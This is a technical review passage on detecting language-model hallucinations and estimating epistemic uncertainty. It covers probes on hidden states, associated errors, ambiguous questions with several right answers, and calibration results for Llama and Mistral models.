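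For each wrong answer, one study blocked the model's attention to the subject of the sentence and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the study classed the error as an associated hallucination, and otherwise as an unassociated one. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama mentioned with Chicago may write that he was born there, which would be an associated hallucination. If the model knows nothing about a person, it may name a plausible city, which would be an unassociated one. About 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

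They then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and compared the probes with the answer's probability and the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table shows AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
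| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Hidden states still carry some information about truth, since 0.69 is clearly above chance. The comparison is somewhat circular because Cheang and colleagues defined the two groups by reliance on the subject, which they acknowledge makes the attention results partly predictable. But the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity show the same gap, and neither was used to define the groups.

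Associated errors were also more common for popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. For the least popular subjects, 5% of Llama's answers were correct and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 52% were correct and 14% were associated errors, which was nearly a third of the errors. A detector tested mostly on obscure subjects would therefore perform better in testing than in ordinary use.

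The closest equivalent with a supplied text is the misreading "ninety", which measures of reliance on the text tend to miss. Unlike a wrong birthplace, this error conflicts with the prompt, so a hidden state could represent the mismatch. The Grounding Probes' results on RAGTruth's questions suggest that hidden states do represent many such conflicts, but those results don't separate copied misreadings from invented details.

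Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with supplied texts. One could block attention to the clause an answer came from, group the errors by how much the prediction changed, and test a detector on each group. If the detector found only the errors that didn't depend on any clause, it would be detecting whether the model relied on the text, and it would still miss errors where the model misread the text.

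Information from outside the answering model can help detect confident errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that when a model gives much the same answer every time, other models disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong. Comparing models in this way misses an error when they all misread the text in the same way.

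### Questions with several right answers

Ambiguity can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Suppose a lease lists five duties for a departing tenant and the answer key contains only one. A model that can identify all five and picks one at random will be marked wrong 80% of the time. A probe fitted to those labels will learn to predict a high risk of error on questions with several correct answers, even when the model can identify all of them.

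Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define epistemic uncertainty as $\text{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)$, as Bakman and colleagues do, but over whole answers grouped by meaning. They prove that the model's output distribution $P$ alone doesn't determine it. The true distribution $P^*$ might equal $P$, so that the uncertainty is zero, or it might put all its probability on the answer that is least likely under $P$. With $K$ possible answers, $P$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$, so the uncertainty would be at least $\ln K$.

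The theorem doesn't cover hidden states, which could contain a sign of ambiguity that the output lacks. Tomov and colleagues tested this possibility. They estimated true answer frequencies for two existing sets of ambiguous questions by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, for instance, the estimates are 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state of the question's last token to predict the epistemic uncertainty itself.

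The table shows how well several methods ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers six models, except for the disagreement figures, which come from two groups of three. TriviaQA questions have a single answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | AmbigQA, with frequencies | MAQA, with frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
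| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Small network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |

Every method performs worse on ambiguous questions, including iterative prompting, which was designed for such questions. The probes' performance drops less than that of the other methods, mostly because it starts lower. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores rank questions in the wrong direction.

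These results don't show that the methods fail to predict errors. A model that nearly always answers "Elsa" is nearly always right, but by this definition it has high epistemic uncertainty because it rarely gives the answer "Anna". Wikipedia counts are also a debatable standard for how often a perfect model should give each answer. The MAQA set has only 468 questions, which isn't much for training a probe.

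Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) predict errors directly in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. They count an answer as right if it matches any of the listed answers, and they find that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. Their remedy is to train two error predictors, $E_u$ for unambiguous questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones, and to combine them using an estimate $\hat a$ of the chance that the question is ambiguous:

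$$\hat c = (1-\hat a)\,E_u + \hat a\,E_a.$$

Suppose a model's sampled answers are split between two names. The predictor for unambiguous questions might output 1, because the split suggests an error, while the predictor for ambiguous questions outputs −2. If $\hat a$ is 0.1, the combined output is 0.7, which $\sigma$ converts to a 67% chance of error. If $\hat a$ is 0.8, the combined output is −1.4 and the chance is 20%. Adding information about ambiguity in this way, or as an adjustment to a single predictor, raised PRR by more than 10 points for some scores on standard datasets. It helped even on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

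Hidden states were the best single source of information about ambiguity on AmbigQA. A logistic regression on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.54 or 0.55 for the output-based scores. But the same approach scored 0.60 on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence and 0.56 on TriviaQA, where the output-based scores did about as well.

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for ambiguity directions by subtracting the hidden states for clear rewrites from those for the original ambiguous sentences. They found separate directions for four kinds of ambiguity, including words with two senses and sentences with two grammatical structures. Adding these directions to the hidden states shifted the models' judgments more for ambiguous sentences than for clear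 ones, but the effect was weak.

The next step was to fine-tune models with a penalty on changes to the hidden states outside the space spanned by these directions. For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) changed as follows:

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.543 |
| Adding an ambiguity direction | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
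| Fine-tuning restricted to random directions | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning restricted to ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The ambiguity directions lowered the error a little further but hardly changed a measure of how useful the confidence was for decisions (0.778, compared with 0.777 for ordinary fine-tuning). Nikas and colleagues warn that they haven't separated ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty, so the directions may partly represent those.

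### Why ambiguity and ignorance occur together

Correcting a score for ambiguity could also remove useful information. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, argue that models learn ambiguous distributions less accurately. They analyse a simplified model in which $k$ of the $d$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely to come next. Aleatoric uncertainty is then $\ln k$, and epistemic error tends to rise with $k$ too, for four reasons:

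- The number of contexts the final layer can store is roughly proportional to its number of parameters divided by $k$.
- The length of hidden state needed to represent any such distribution grows in proportion to $k$.
- Late in training, the remaining KL divergence after $t$ steps is about $k(d-k)/(td)$, so at the same point in training it is nearly twice as large for ten possible tokens as for five.
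- Training on one sampled token at a time leaves an error proportional to $(k-1)/k$, which is zero for a single possible token and reaches 80% of its maximum at five.

The second reason probably matters little for a question with five right answers. In an idealised model, a hidden state of length $2k$ is enough for $k$ right answers, and Llama 2 7B's hidden states have length 4,096. The other three reasons could matter even when $k$ is small. Zucchet and colleagues report the same pattern in language models trained on real text.

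A score that responds to ambiguity may therefore indirectly track some epistemic error. It will be too high if the model has learned all five of the tenant's duties perfectly, and too low if the model has learned one wrong notice period with complete confidence. Separating the effects of ambiguity and epistemic error on the score requires questions that differ in ambiguity but not in how well the model has learned the answers.

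### When an error score measures epistemic uncertainty

For a question with a single right answer $y^*$, epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln P(y^*)$. If the system samples its answer from $P$, then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1-P(y^*) = 1-e^{-\text{epistemic uncertainty}}.$$

The chance of error rises with epistemic uncertainty, so ranking answers by either gives the same order. The relationship is weaker if the system always gives its most probable answer, as in the main tests of Feature-Gaps. The answer is then certain to be right when epistemic uncertainty is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because $y^*$ has more than half the probability, but it may be right or wrong above that level.

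When a question has several acceptable answers, the two can diverge completely. The made-up cases below assume that answers are sampled. In the last case, the user meant one of the two periods but didn't say which, and the answer key contains only that period.

| Case | Truth | Model | Epistemic uncertainty | Chance of being marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial knowledge | "sixty" 1 | "sixty" 0.5, "ninety" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
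| Two right answers, one favourite | "Elsa" 0.67, "Anna" 0.33 | "Elsa" 0.99, "Anna" 0.01 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Unclear question | "sixty" 0.5, "ninety" 0.5 | "sixty" 0.5, "ninety" 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A score fitted to correctness will treat the last case like the first, unless the hidden states show that the question was unclear and the classifier uses this. Better labels can reduce the problem. Bakman and colleagues' judge could accept accurate answers missing from the key, which removes many false errors. Their labels would still count "Elsa" as right every time, so fitting to them doesn't train the score to reflect the missing "Anna". A user checking an answer would want such a score, but it isn't the quantity in their derivation.

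It may not be possible to measure epistemic uncertainty directly. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out that data contain no ground truth for it, and that in most methods the designer's choice of settings directly influences the estimate. Correctness labels avoid this problem by giving the score something observable to predict, but the score then estimates the chance of error in a particular mix of questions, as marked by a particular judge.

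It is therefore safer to call the Feature-Gaps score an estimated chance of error than a measure of epistemic uncertainty. On clear questions with one answer, which make up much of ordinary document search, the score may also rank answers roughly by epistemic uncertainty. To test whether it measures epistemic uncertainty more generally, one could collect questions that a model reliably answers correctly from a lease, some with one valid answer and some with five. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be about equally low for both groups. If the score were consistently higher for the questions with five answers, it would be responding to ambiguity, even if it predicted errors well elsewhere.
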